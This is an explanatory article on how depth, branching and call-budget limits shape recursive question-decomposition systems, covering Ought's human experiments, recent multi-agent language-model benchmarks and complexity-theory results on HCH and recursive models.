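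Even one layer of decomposition can lower scores on some kinds of problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent by itself and 50.6 per cent in the recursive system at depth 1. Its logic score rose from 53.6 to 86.7, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. With hints on how to divide the problems, it solved 65.6 per cent overall and its mathematics score recovered to 32.0. Both recursive runs used the same depth, so a low score at some depth may reflect badly chosen subquestions rather than the depth itself.

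### A reproduction at depth 2

Wang reproduced part of this work with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and also tested a depth of 2. One task was retrieval, in which models had to find a number hidden in irrelevant text. The other was OOLONG, with texts of up to 65,536 tokens.

| Task | Model | Whole text, no recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, % correct | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
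| | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG, % score | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| Retrieval, seconds per question | DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.6 | 89.3 | 344.5 |

The most striking gain is DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 per cent on OOLONG at depth 1, but it is weak evidence of better reasoning. Wang inspected the run that had scored zero and saw that the model had found the answers but written them as long explanations, while the scoring program accepted only a fixed format, such as "Answer: number". The recursive system may have helped mainly by getting more answers into that format. Kimi K2, which had no such problem, did much better when it read the whole text directly.

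On the retrieval task, DeepSeek took almost 100 times as long at depth 2 as it did without recursion, and its accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. One question was about a number in the text, but at depth 2 the model wrongly listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics and came from its training data.

Wang's figures don't isolate the effect of the first layer. In the runs without recursion, the model received the text directly and wrote no code. Depth 1 introduced both the code environment and the subquestions, so either could have caused the losses. Comparing depth 1 with depth 2 is cleaner, and accuracy fell in three cases and stayed the same in the fourth. But Wang ran each condition only once on 20 questions, so one answer on the retrieval task changes accuracy by five percentage points.

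Wang's table gives GPT-5's OOLONG score at depth 1 as 56.5, but the current version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues gives 56.0 at depth 1 and 56.5 at depth 2.

### Changing the depth but not the number of agents

A greater depth usually also allows more workers, which makes it hard to tell which of the two matters. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on everyday assignments and research reports, with a maximum of two to six agents including the root. With a maximum of four, the score on everyday assignments was 71.8 at depth 1, 66.4 at depth 2 and 63.2 at depth 3. The score on research reports fell less, from 55.2 to 54.9 and then 52.2. Depth 1 was best for every maximum at which they tried more than one depth.

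They attribute this to the tasks having few natural dividing points. They represented each task as a network of steps, linked wherever one step depends on another, and counted the single links whose removal would split the network in two. Everyday assignments had 2.82 such links on average, which divide a task into about four parts. A root agent and three subagents can cover these parts at depth 1, so a second layer has nothing to do. At depth 3 the four agents still did better than a single agent, which scored 53.6 on everyday assignments and 51.5 on research reports.

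In programming tasks, more of the steps depended on one another. Three existing methods for dividing work among agents all did worse on these tasks than a single agent. The method that Yuan and colleagues designed to divide work only at those dependencies roughly matched the single agent. For work like this, the best depth may be 0.

### Models trained to use subquestions

None of these models had been trained to use the trees they worked in. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to do this, rewarding each copy for success on its own subtask. One of their environments is a crafting game in which an item's ingredients may also need several rounds of crafting. In the hardest tasks, the chain of ingredients is seven to nine levels deep. The length of the text doesn't matter much here, because the recipes already form a tree.

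The researchers trained the model on medium tasks, with four to six levels of ingredients and a depth limit of 6, then raised the limit to 12 for the tests. The model solved 88 per cent of the hardest tasks, while a model trained to work alone solved 20 per cent, even though its context was large enough for all of them. The recursive model went as deep as 10 levels, beyond its training limit of 6.

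These results show that a trained model can make good use of a deep tree. They don't show how much of the gain depends on depth, because Gandhi and colleagues compared recursion with a single agent and did not test the same trained model at depth 1. Yang and colleagues prove that depth greatly affects what a recursive model can compute in theory, but their theorems apply to an ideal model.

### Nesting limits in agent software

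Software for AI agents often has a built-in depth limit, which an experimenter may inherit without noticing. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* describes a system with a default limit of 3, which users can change. Every subagent has the same tools as its parent and can start further subagents until the tree reaches the limit. Gandhi and colleagues, writing in May 2026, report that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do not go beyond depth 1. But Yuan and colleagues ran their tests at depths 2 and 3 on the command-line version of Codex, so researchers can build deeper trees on top of such software.

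These settings can change with any release, so anyone experimenting on a commercial agent should record its version and current depth limit, and run a simple nested task to check that a subagent can start another one. Otherwise, an experiment meant to compare depth 1 with depth 3 could end up comparing two runs at depth 1.

### Choosing a cap from the depth that workers use

Workers often stop well short of the depth limit, so a designer can run a pilot with a generous limit and see how deep the trees go. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* reports the largest record of tree depths, from DOLORES, an agent with no depth limit. The table compares DOLORES with the trained models of Gandhi and colleagues.

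| Task | Depth limit | Depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting game | 12 in tests | Up to 10 |
| Questions about long game transcripts | 2 | 1 in nearly all successful runs |
| Web research | 4 | 2.9 on average where a single agent also succeeded, 4 where only the recursive agent did |
| DOLORES, all tasks | None | 2.9 on average, above 10 in 12 of 14,148 runs |

For the transcripts, a limit of 1 would have worked almost as well as 2, because the agents had to split the text only once for each piece to fit into one model's context. In web research, however, the recursive agent reached the limit of 4 on the questions that only it could answer. A higher limit might have let it answer more questions, so a designer who sees this in a pilot should raise the limit and rerun it.

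The 12 deepest DOLORES runs all ended without a depth limit. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) still recommends a limit, such as 10, for practical use, because it would leave more than 99.9 per cent of runs unchanged and stop any that might otherwise go on forever. However, a limit of 10 does almost nothing to control cost, because a full tree of that depth with three subquestions per question contains 88,573 questions.

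## Setting the branching limit and the total number of calls

In an experiment with human workers, the participants' time limits the total number of calls. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with its web app Mosaic, about one a week. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and they usually had 90 seconds for each workspace.

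One person needs 5 to 10 minutes to answer such a question. With decomposition, each question took at least one to two hours, so the groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. The sessions are therefore weak evidence about whether decomposition works on these questions.

### How many calls fit into an hour

Eight people working for an hour at 90 seconds a call can make at most 40 calls each, or 320 in total. The second Mosaic session had five root questions, so an equal division would give each one 64 calls. Mosaic's scheduler spread the work evenly across root questions. Ought had first planned to have a person assign the workspaces, but this was harder than expected.

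Assume that a question with subquestions takes two calls, one to write the subquestions and one to combine the answers, and that a question on the last level takes one. A full tree then needs

calls = 2 × (1 + b + … + b^(d−1)) + b^d.

With *b* = 3, this gives 2 × 4 + 9 = 17 calls at depth 2, 2 × 13 + 27 = 53 at depth 3, and 2 × 40 + 81 = 161 at depth 4. Depth 3 is therefore the deepest that fits into 64 calls. If the group worked on a single question, it could use all 320 calls on it, which is enough for depth 4.

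A real session allows fewer calls. Participants spent part of the hour discussing strategy, and if that took half the time, each question would get 32 calls, enough only for depth 2. At the start, three of the eight people also have to wait because there are only five root workspaces.

If the "one to two hours" per question is the total working time of all participants, it equals 40 to 80 calls of 90 seconds each, so a limit of 64 calls would be enough for some questions but not others. If it is elapsed time, the questions needed several times as much labour.

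A small group also weakens the isolation between workers. If eight people share 53 calls, each handles six or seven, and by the sixth a worker may have a good idea of the passage and the root question. Giving each call to a different person would avoid this but require 53 people, and Ought wanted a mostly stable group because participants needed practice at splitting questions.

Using oracle participants can allow a tree one more level within a limit on total calls. The root of a three-way tree of depth 4 has three subtrees of depth 3, which need 53 calls each. If oracles answer two of the root's subquestions, the tree needs 57 calls: two at the root, two from the oracles and 53 for the remaining subtree. The experiment then tests decomposition below the root on only one of the three subquestions.

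### Limiting characters instead of seconds

The 90-second limit forced participants to split questions, but Ought found that it also made them work frantically, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters of input and output per workspace.

A character limit restricts how much a worker knows about the whole, which is the condition the experimenters want to study. A time limit also restricts how carefully she can think about what she has read, and it affects slow readers more.

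Without a time limit, the number of people no longer determines the number of calls. If workers take three minutes on average, the eight people make 160 calls in an hour, or 32 per question, and a three-way tree of depth 3 no longer fits. A designer who limits characters instead of time therefore needs a pilot to find out how long a call takes. A character limit also restricts branching, because a worker who can write 400 characters and asks five subquestions has at most 80 for each.

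### A game with one honest and one malicious expert

In March 2019, Ought switched from producing answers to judging them, partly because any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree. The new experiments used a game about album reviews from the music website Pitchfork, in which the root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. Two experts could read the whole review. One proposed an honest answer, and the other tried to get a wrong but plausible answer accepted. A judge had to pick the honest answer after reading at most 650 characters, which was never the whole review.

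The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. The experts could lie about anything except quotations and their positions in the text. Each question again received two competing answers, and a different judge chose between them under the same rules. A branch ended when a judge chose an answer without asking any questions.

A limit of six subquestions per question allows very large trees. A full tree has 43 questions at depth 2 and 259 at depth 3, including the root. In an extreme case, one tree ran for more than two months without producing an answer to the root question. It had 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. A full tree of depth 2 has the same number of subquestions, so a tree can reach this size without going deep.

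The 195 assignments average about 4.5 for each of the 43 questions, more than twice the allowance in the Mosaic example. Every question in the game needs an answer from each expert and a decision from a judge. If each of these counts as a call, a question on the last level takes three calls and a question with subquestions takes four. A three-way tree then needs 43 calls at depth 2 and 133 at depth 3, so 64 calls allow only two levels. Having several people vote on each decision, which Ought also began to consider, would multiply the number of calls again.

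### Following only the most interesting branch

To get trees to finish, Ought introduced Most Interesting Branch, a version of the game in which the two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree. On every question off that path, one expert accepts the other's answer, so no judge has to look at it.

In a three-way tree of depth 4, the path contains five questions. The first four take two calls each and the last takes one, counted as in the Mosaic example, for a total of nine. The eight questions off the path need one call each for an uncontested answer, which brings the total to 17 calls, compared with 161 for the full tree. In general, the path version needs *d*(*b* + 1) + 1 calls, so each further level adds *b* + 1 calls, while each further level of the full three-way tree roughly triples the number of calls.

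This works only if the experts choose the right path. Suppose the malicious expert claims that the reviewer disliked the album and supports the claim with slightly distorted accounts of six passages. The honest expert can contest only one of them. Even if the judge on that branch decides correctly, five distortions remain, and the root judge may still believe the false answer. In a full tree, judges would examine all six. Theorists of debate use the same shortcut but assume that both sides play optimally, which volunteers can't be expected to do.

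The experimenters also learn less from each tree because they don't see what judges would have decided on the other branches. A correct answer at the root may depend on concessions that no judge examined.

Ought then decided to devise strategies itself and test them on single-layer trees first. In the film-review experiment that followed, most of the labour went into repeating judgments of the same steps. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total, and Ought collected an average of 7.5 judgments per step, or about 32 judgments per tree. With one judgment per step, the same labour would have covered trees with about 32 steps instead of four.

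### A chain of workers at the same cost

Relay, the chain of volunteer programmers that solved four of 40 problems, did not branch, so every added call extended the same chain.

Ought counted 281 attempts on 40 problems, an average of seven per problem. At ten minutes each, including the time spent reading notes, each problem got about 70 minutes of work. The hardest problems would have taken a person working alone longer. Spending the same labour on only ten problems would have given each one 28 calls and made the failures more informative.

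There were other causes of failure too. Some participants could not have solved the problems even alone, and participants couldn't be sure that the strangers before them hadn't left bugs in the code, as some had.

Long chains can work well when the worker keeps what it has learned. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) tests AI agents that repeatedly improve solutions to engineering problems. On ten tasks, it divided 256 steps among 1 to 16 independent chains and kept the best result. On a scale where 1 is the best result of any configuration, a single chain scored 1.00, two or four chains 0.99, eight chains 0.97 and sixteen chains 0.91. Starting a new chain discards the accumulated context. The loss from running a few chains in parallel was small, so this is a reasonable choice when time is short but calls are not.

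### Wide and deep trees at the same total

The 64 calls in the Mosaic example allow trees of very different shapes. The table shows the deepest full tree that fits within 64 calls for several values of *b*. The last column divides 400 characters of reading equally among the answers a parent receives.

| Subquestions per question | Depth | Calls | Questions on the last level | Calls for splitting and combining | Characters per answer |
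|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 46 | 16 | 30 | 200 |
| 3 | 3 | 53 | 27 | 26 | 133 |
| 6 | 2 | 50 | 36 | 14 | 66 |
| 62 | 1 | 64 | 62 | 2 | 6 |

Wider trees leave more calls for the last level, where workers read the material. The two-way tree uses about two thirds of its calls to split questions and combine answers. But in the widest tree, the worker at the root can read only six characters of each answer, enough for "yes" or "no". The six-way tree is a reasonable choice if answers fit in 66 characters, and the three-way tree is reasonable if workers need a full sentence.

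For language models, cost also depends on the length of the messages. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives an approximate formula for a full tree with *N* workers on the last level, each using an amount *x* of computing, and messages of length *m*:

B ≈ N × (x + 2mb/(b − 1)).

The tree has about *Nb*/(*b* − 1) parent-child links, and each adds 2*m* of message overhead. The overhead per last-level worker is therefore 4*m* with *b* = 2, 3*m* with *b* = 3, and about 2.2*m* with *b* = 10. Most of the reduction comes from the first few extra subquestions, so message overhead is a good reason to split questions more than two ways but a poor reason to split them ten ways.

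Wide trees may also lose less of what the workers find. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models a tree in which *N* findings have to reach the root. An agent that reads *b* items passes each one on with probability *Cb*^(−δ), where *C* is the chance that a single item survives and δ measures the effect of crowding. If every finding passes through *k* summaries, each summary covers *N*^(1/*k*) items, and the expected number of findings that arrive is

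Y = C^k × N^(1−δ).

Crowding has the same total effect for every shape, because a narrow tree has less crowding at each level but more levels. Only *C*^*k* depends on the shape. Since *C* can't be greater than 1, adding a level never increases the number of findings that reach the root.

He estimated *C* from recordings of a web-research agent. In 550 cases the agent received a single search result, and it mentioned that result in its next message 57 per cent of the time. With ten results it mentioned 3.5 on average, and with about 41 it mentioned 13.4. He also estimated, from teams of agents, that about one instruction in sixteen goes wrong between agents. With both losses, each added level keeps only about 54 per cent of the findings.

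The figure is probably too pessimistic for question trees, because it includes search results the agent didn't need as losses, whereas a worker who asks three subquestions usually needs all three answers. The effect is in the same direction as in the experiment on novels, where summaries from one level below the root were more useful for answering questions than the final summary.

Deeper trees have one advantage in He's model, because errors that reach the root stay there and the root of a deeper tree reads fewer items. If 2 per cent of items are wrong, the best compromise is two summaries per finding for 100 findings and three for 10,000. This calculation favours depth too much because it assumes that a single wrong item ruins the final answer, which He concedes is too harsh.

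### How many answers a parent can use

The number of answers a parent can handle depends on its training as well as the space it has. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to fill in tables of facts. A lead agent could only hand out subtasks, and up to ten subagents worked on them in parallel. Without further training, the model's score rose at first with more subagents but fell with ten. Xu and colleagues think conflicting answers overwhelmed the lead agent.

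When Xu and colleagues trained the lead agent and the subagents together, the score kept rising up to ten subagents and reached 40.0 per cent, compared with 28.1 per cent for a model trained to work alone. Training only the subagents improved the accuracy of table entries about as much as training only the lead agent, so a parent that struggles with ten answers may only need better answers. Extra workers helped in these tests, but larger teams also made more calls, so the results don't show whether a wider tree would help with the same total number of calls.

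Yuan and colleagues used a maximum of four agents in their tests of depth, and also varied that maximum at depth 1. The agent counts include the root agent, and the token counts are the total input for all tasks.

| Maximum number of agents | Everyday assignments: score | Input tokens, millions | Research reports: score | Input tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | 165 | 51.2 | 2,578 |
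| 3 | 69.3 | 172 | 55.0 | 2,694 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 185 | 55.2 | 2,745 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 239 | 52.9 | 3,913 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 352 | 53.7 | 6,312 |

Adding agents, up to four, improved scores with little increase in token use. With six, the system used about twice as many tokens as with four and did worse on both kinds of task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point for teams of engineering agents. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew, then rose once coordination became the main use of tokens.

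A branching limit doesn't determine how many subagents a model will start. In the accounting tasks of *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started 4.9 per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 started fewer than one. Claude Fable 5's score fell by 0.8 percentage points with the agent software in which it delegated this much. Only Grok 4.5, which delegated less often, improved clearly. Researchers who compare branching limits should therefore record how many subagents each model started, because two different limits may produce the same trees.

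Extra subagents save time only if they shorten the slowest branch. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) measures waiting time as the lead agent's own steps plus, for each round of delegation, the steps of the slowest subagent. If three subagents need 5, 5 and 20 steps, the lead agent waits 20 steps. A fourth subagent shortens the wait only if it takes over some of the third's work.

### Many small calls or a few large ones

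When the total number of calls is fixed, adding workers leaves fewer calls for each one. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a parent agent had a budget of 50 model calls, and each subagent had five turns to work on a proof that a computer could check. The subagents used most of their turns to search a library of existing mathematics and submitted only about one attempt each. GPT-5.4 made 11.5 searches per submission in its first round of subagents, compared with 5.3 when it worked as a single agent with ten turns.

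Five turns served as a trial because the parent could resume promising subagents. In a tree where each worker gets only one call, a limit this tight would end most attempts before the worker could learn from a failure. Ought's 90-second workspaces carried the same risk because participants had to spend part of that time reading.

According to *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, it is better to spend the budget on fewer workers with more computing each if the rate at which the group improves with more workers (*t*) is no greater than the rate at which one worker improves with more computing (β). When workers tend to make the same mistakes, *t* approaches 0, so adding copies of one model may help little.

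Whether dividing a fixed total improves results also depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Teams and single agents had the same maximum total number of steps, so each team member had fewer than a single agent. In one kind of team, which resembles a tree of depth 1, a central agent hands out subtasks and combines the results. These teams scored 0.631 on average on financial analysis, compared with 0.349 for single agents. On a planning task based on Minecraft, they scored 0.282, compared with 0.568 for single agents.

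In the financial task, one agent could study news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effects on operations. The planning task did not divide up in this way. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job needed its own agent. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of the tasks.

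A strict limit on total calls would make these comparisons more exact. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens only on average, at about 4,800 per trial, and that the central-agent teams took 27.7 turns while single agents took 7.2. The newer study sets a token ceiling for every run and counts messages between agents towards it. The program prompts the agents to conclude when the remaining tokens fall below 15 per cent of the basic budget or twice the size of a typical call, whichever is larger. The run ends when too few tokens remain for one typical call. Experimenters can use the same rule to compare wide and deep trees, provided that the calls for splitting questions and combining answers count towards the total.

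## What a depth limit allows in complexity theory

In an ideal tree, workers make no mistakes and always choose good subquestions, so the tree's limits alone determine which problems it can solve. The central result is that HCH can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE if every worker is a polynomial-time algorithm and the depth limit grows polynomially with *n*, the length of the root question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification as recursion of polynomial depth.

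Each worker's time limit must depend on *n*, not on the length of the question she receives. Otherwise every worker could pass on a question twice as long as the one she received, and after *n* levels the questions would be 2^*n* times as long as the first. With a limit set by *n*, every question, answer and page of notes in the tree has polynomial length.

### A formula as a question tree

To prove that the tree can solve everything in PSPACE, it is enough to show that it can solve the game version of SAT. A polynomial-time algorithm can translate any other PSPACE question into this game, so the root worker can do the translation herself. The translation produces a quantified Boolean formula, such as

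∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z).

In words, there is a value of *x* such that, for both values of *y*, some value of *z* makes both "*x* or *y*" and "not *y*, or *z*" true. The first player chooses *x* and *z*, the second player chooses *y*, and the formula is true if the first player can force a win. All the quantifiers (the symbols ∃ and ∀) are at the front of the formula. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Restricted forms of TQBF that are PSPACE-complete*, notes that this loses no generality, because a polynomial-time algorithm can rewrite any formula in this form.

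A worker who receives a formula with quantifiers removes the first quantifier and asks two subquestions about the rest of the formula, namely whether it is true with that quantifier's variable set to false and whether it is true with the variable set to true. She answers yes if at least one answer is yes when the quantifier was ∃, or if both are when it was ∀. A worker with no quantifiers left knows the value of every variable and evaluates the formula directly. The course notes *PSPACE-Complete Problems* give this strategy as a short recursive program.

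The tree for the formula above has depth 3 and 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 questions. The table shows the two lowest levels.

| Values already fixed | Result with z false | Result with z true | Does some z work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x false, y false | false | false | no |
| x false, y true | false | true | yes |
| x true, y false | true | true | yes |
| x true, y true | false | true | yes |

These are 12 of the 15 questions. The worker who has *x* false needs a yes for both values of *y*, gets a no when *y* is false, and answers no. The worker who has *x* true gets two yeses and answers yes. The root worker needs only one yes, so the formula is true. In the game, the first player wins by making *x* true and later making *z* true.

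Workers who ask one subquestion at a time can sometimes skip the second. If everyone tries "false" first, this tree needs 11 questions instead of 15, but for some formulas trying "false" first saves no questions. In general, a formula with *n* variables needs depth *n* and up to 2^(*n*+1) − 1 questions. Each worker only substitutes one value and reads two one-word answers.

The same kind of tree can count things, such as the prime numbers up to 2^*n*, a problem Irving and colleagues mention. A worker given a range of numbers can ask for the count in each half and add the two answers. Workers on the last level each test a single number. With *n* = 10, the tree has depth 10 and 2,047 questions, and the answer is 172.

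### Why polynomial depth cannot go beyond PSPACE

The other half of the proof requires a single algorithm to reproduce the tree's answer with polynomial memory. The algorithm first acts as the root worker. When she asks a subquestion, it stores her workspace, opens a new one and acts as the worker who receives the subquestion. When that worker answers, the algorithm copies the answer into the parent's workspace, erases the child's and continues as the parent.

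At any moment it stores only the workspaces on one path from the root. If the depth is *d* and a workspace takes up at most *s* units of memory, including everything a worker needs for her calculations, the total is about

(d + 1) × s.

A polynomial-time worker can use only a polynomial amount of memory, so *s* is polynomial. If the depth *d* is also polynomial, then so is the product *sd*, and the problem is in PSPACE.

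In the example, the algorithm goes through 15 questions but has at most four workspaces open at once. For formulas, *PSPACE-Complete Problems* gives a total space that grows only in proportion to *n*, because each open workspace stores little more than the progress made on its question. A formula with 50 variables needs 51 open workspaces, but its tree has about 2.3 quadrillion questions, which would take about 70 years to go through at a million per second.

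### What a tighter limit costs

If the depth limit *d* is smaller than the number of variables, the workers on the last level still have *n* − *d* variables to deal with. The obvious method is to try every combination, which means 2^(*n*−*d*) assignments for each worker. With 50 variables:

| Depth | Variables left for each last-level worker | Assignments she must check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 |
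| 40 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 30 | about 1.1 billion |

The whole tree checks 2^50 assignments in every row. Under a tighter depth limit, each worker has to check more of them and soon runs out of time. Some methods can shorten the search for many formulas, but no known algorithm avoids exponential growth for all formulas.

The tree still works if its depth falls short of the number of variables, *n*, by no more than a fixed multiple of log *n*, because each last-level worker can then check the remaining assignments in polynomial time. With 50 variables and a tree 11 levels short, each of these workers has 2,048 assignments to check, fewer than 50². Workers can also reduce the depth by fixing several variables at once. If each fixes five, it asks 32 subquestions, and 50 variables need only depth 10. But a worker who fixes *k* variables asks 2^*k* subquestions, so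 with polynomial branching *k* can't exceed a fixed multiple of log *n*, and the depth can shrink only by about that factor.

With constant depth, the gain disappears altogether. Suppose the depth is 3 and every worker asks at most *n*² subquestions. The tree has at most

1 + n² + n⁴ + n⁶

questions, which is a polynomial number, and each takes polynomial time. One algorithm could therefore do all the work in polynomial time, so the tree solves only problems in P, as a single worker could. Ought's thought experiment, which turned fifteen minutes into about 2,500 hours with a tree of depth 2, is a gain of this kind. It would matter a great deal to the person with the question, but complexity classes ignore polynomial factors.

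The same holds for depth proportional to log *n* if each worker asks a fixed number of subquestions. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing the best holiday destination when the human can compare only two at a time. A tree for 1,024 destinations has depth 10 and 2,047 questions, about twice the number of destinations. If the number of subquestions per worker instead grows polynomially with *n*, the total number of questions can reach roughly *n*^(log *n*), which grows faster than any polynomial, and the argument for P no longer works.

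The P result also depends on how many possibilities a worker can consider. Obiedkov's lecture *The Polynomial Hierarchy* (2025) discusses problems that need only a few levels but have exponentially many options at each. One is deciding whether a given logical formula is as short as possible, which means that every shorter formula differs from it in truth value on at least one assignment. A tree could settle this at depth 2, with one level for the shorter formulas and one for the assignments, if workers could ask exponentially many subquestions. One level of such branching gives NP, and each further level gives a class at least as large. Polynomial-time workers can't ask that many subquestions, so someone else would have to pick out the right one, as the two sides do in debate.

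Constant depth is weaker than polynomial depth only if P is smaller than PSPACE, which nobody had proved when Obiedkov gave this lecture in December 2025.

### Hubinger's chain of workers

Hubinger's 2020 proof that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE doesn't limit depth. It uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed list of rules. For any PSPACE problem, some Turing machine solves it using a polynomial number of cells.

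In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the root worker asks whether the machine will accept or reject from its initial state. The next worker receives the machine's state and the contents of its tape, applies one rule, and asks the same question about the new state and tape. This continues until a worker finds that the machine has halted and returns "accept" or "reject", which the workers above pass up unchanged. The tape has polynomial length, so every worker has time to copy it.

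Each worker asks only one subquestion, so the tree is a chain as long as the machine's run. Its depth can be exponential in the amount of memory the machine uses. For example, a machine that counts through every binary number that fits in 20 cells takes more than a million steps, so the chain would need a depth of more than a million.

The workers can avoid this by halving the run. To find the machine's state and tape 2^20 steps from now, a worker first asks for the state and tape after 2^19 steps. She then gives that answer to a second worker and asks for the state and tape 2^19 steps later. Each worker below her halves the run in the same way, until workers at depth 20 each carry out a single step. The tree has 2,097,151 questions, about twice as many as a chain for the same number of steps, but its depth is 20 instead of about a million. A machine with polynomial memory stops within an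 exponential number of steps, and the logarithm of that number is polynomial. Halving therefore gives another proof, without formulas, that polynomial depth is enough for PSPACE. Irving and colleagues halve simulations in the same way for debate.

The lower depth doesn't make the answer arrive sooner, because each worker has to wait for the result of the first half of her run before she can ask about the second. The single steps still happen one after another. In the formula tree, by contrast, the two subquestions don't depend on each other, so all the workers on a level can work at once.

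### Asking about one cell at one moment

A problem in EXP may need exponential memory as well as exponential time. The machine's tape then doesn't fit into a question, so workers can't pass it on. A commenter under Hubinger's post sketched a way around this, and Hubinger published a full proof soon afterwards. He had already used the same method in the original post for another training scheme, market making.

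Each worker asks about one tape cell at one step and identifies both by number, so the workers never write down the tape. Even if the machine runs for exponentially many steps, each step's number has only polynomially many digits, just as the number one million has only seven digits.

To find the machine's state and the symbol under its head after step *i*, a worker asks for the same two facts after step *i* − 1, along with the symbols immediately to the left and right of the head. The earlier state and symbol determine which rule the machine applied and which way the head moved, so she can work out what the head is reading now. A worker who has to name the symbol *j* cells from the head asks which way the head moved and then asks about the same cell one step earlier. Workers can answer questions about step 0 without asking anything further. The root worker calculates a number of steps by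 which the machine must have stopped and asks for its state after that many steps.

Workers on separate branches will often ask about the same cell at the same step without knowing it. Their answers have to agree, or the tree would combine facts from different runs. Obiedkov explains, for a closely related proof, that correct answers cannot conflict because the machine is deterministic, so each cell has only one possible content at each step.

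This strategy needs exponential depth because each question goes back only one step. Halving can't help, since the worker would have to write down the whole tape at the midpoint. With plain text, a tree of polynomial depth can solve only problems in PSPACE, so no strategy can solve every problem in EXP at that depth unless PSPACE and EXP are the same class.

### Adding pointers

In strong HCH, the tape can be as long as needed. Hubinger stores it as linked lists that start at the machine's head, so each piece of text contains one symbol and a pointer to the next piece. A worker opens the piece next to the head, applies one rule and passes on the new pointers without reading the rest. The original chain of workers can simulate any machine that eventually stops, however much memory it uses. Strong HCH without a depth limit can therefore solve every decidable problem, meaning every yes-or-no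 problem that some algorithm always answers correctly in finite time.

Pointers also make halving possible again, because a worker can receive the midpoint as a few pointers and pass them on unread. With polynomial depth *d*, the tree can follow a machine for 2^*d* steps, which is enough for every problem in EXP. It can't solve problems outside EXP, because polynomial depth and branching allow at most exponentially many calls, and an algorithm could carry them all out and store every text the workers write in exponential time. Giving workers pointers therefore changes an experiment's theoretical power as well as its convenience, raising the class from PSPACE to EXP under the same polynomial depth limit.

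### What "accesses" assumes

Hubinger's results are about which complexity classes a training scheme "accesses". The scheme closest to HCH is a form of Christiano's amplification, in which a model M learns to give the answers that a human H gives with M's help. An optimal M always gives H's answer, just as Hugh's machine gives Hugh's. The scheme accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a polynomial-time strategy that leads any optimal M to answer every instance correctly.

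The proofs work backwards from the end of the machine's run. The human H can answer the last question without help, so an optimal model M must also answer it correctly. H can then use M's answer to answer the question before it, and so on up to the root. The argument requires the machine to halt, because HCH doesn't define a single answer when the chain of questions never ends.

The definition does not limit how much computation M needs. H stays within polynomial time only because he gets M's answers immediately, however long they would take to compute. An optimal M must also answer every intermediate question correctly, and there may be exponentially many. Hubinger adds that H may be unable to verify M's final answer, which is certain to be correct only if M is optimal.

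His proofs give lower bounds, so they leave open whether a scheme could solve still harder problems. An argument that Yang and colleagues use for language models shows that weak HCH cannot solve problems outside EXP.

### Recursive models with limited contexts

Yang and colleagues replace the polynomial-time human with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The network has a fixed size and writes one token at a time. They define RM(*S*, *D*, *T*) as the class of yes-or-no problems that such a recursive model can solve with

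- at most *S* tokens in any one context, including the original input whenever the model can see it,
- at most *D* contexts open at once, counting the root, and
- at most *T* tokens generated in total.

All three limits can grow with the length of the input, and *S* must be at least that length. TIME(*t*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in *t* steps, and SPACE(*s*) is the set it can solve using *s* cells. O(*S*) means anything up to a constant multiple of *S*.

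Their main theorem removes the limits on *D* and *T*:

TIME(2^O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), ∞, ∞).

The symbol ⊆ means that the class on the right contains the one on the left. If *S* is polynomial, the left side covers all of EXP. The first proof resembles Hubinger's, with separate questions for the machine's state, the position of its head and the content of a cell at a given time. Each context holds the input and a few numbers.

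If the machine runs for *t* steps, the bound on the number of calls in such a tree grows like 4^*t*, because the same questions come up repeatedly. For a run of 20 steps, that is about a trillion calls, although there are fewer than 1,000 different questions. A program that saved and reused each answer would avoid most of this work, but the basic model can't save answers. Since *t* can be exponential in *S*, the total number of calls without saved answers can be doubly exponential in *S*.

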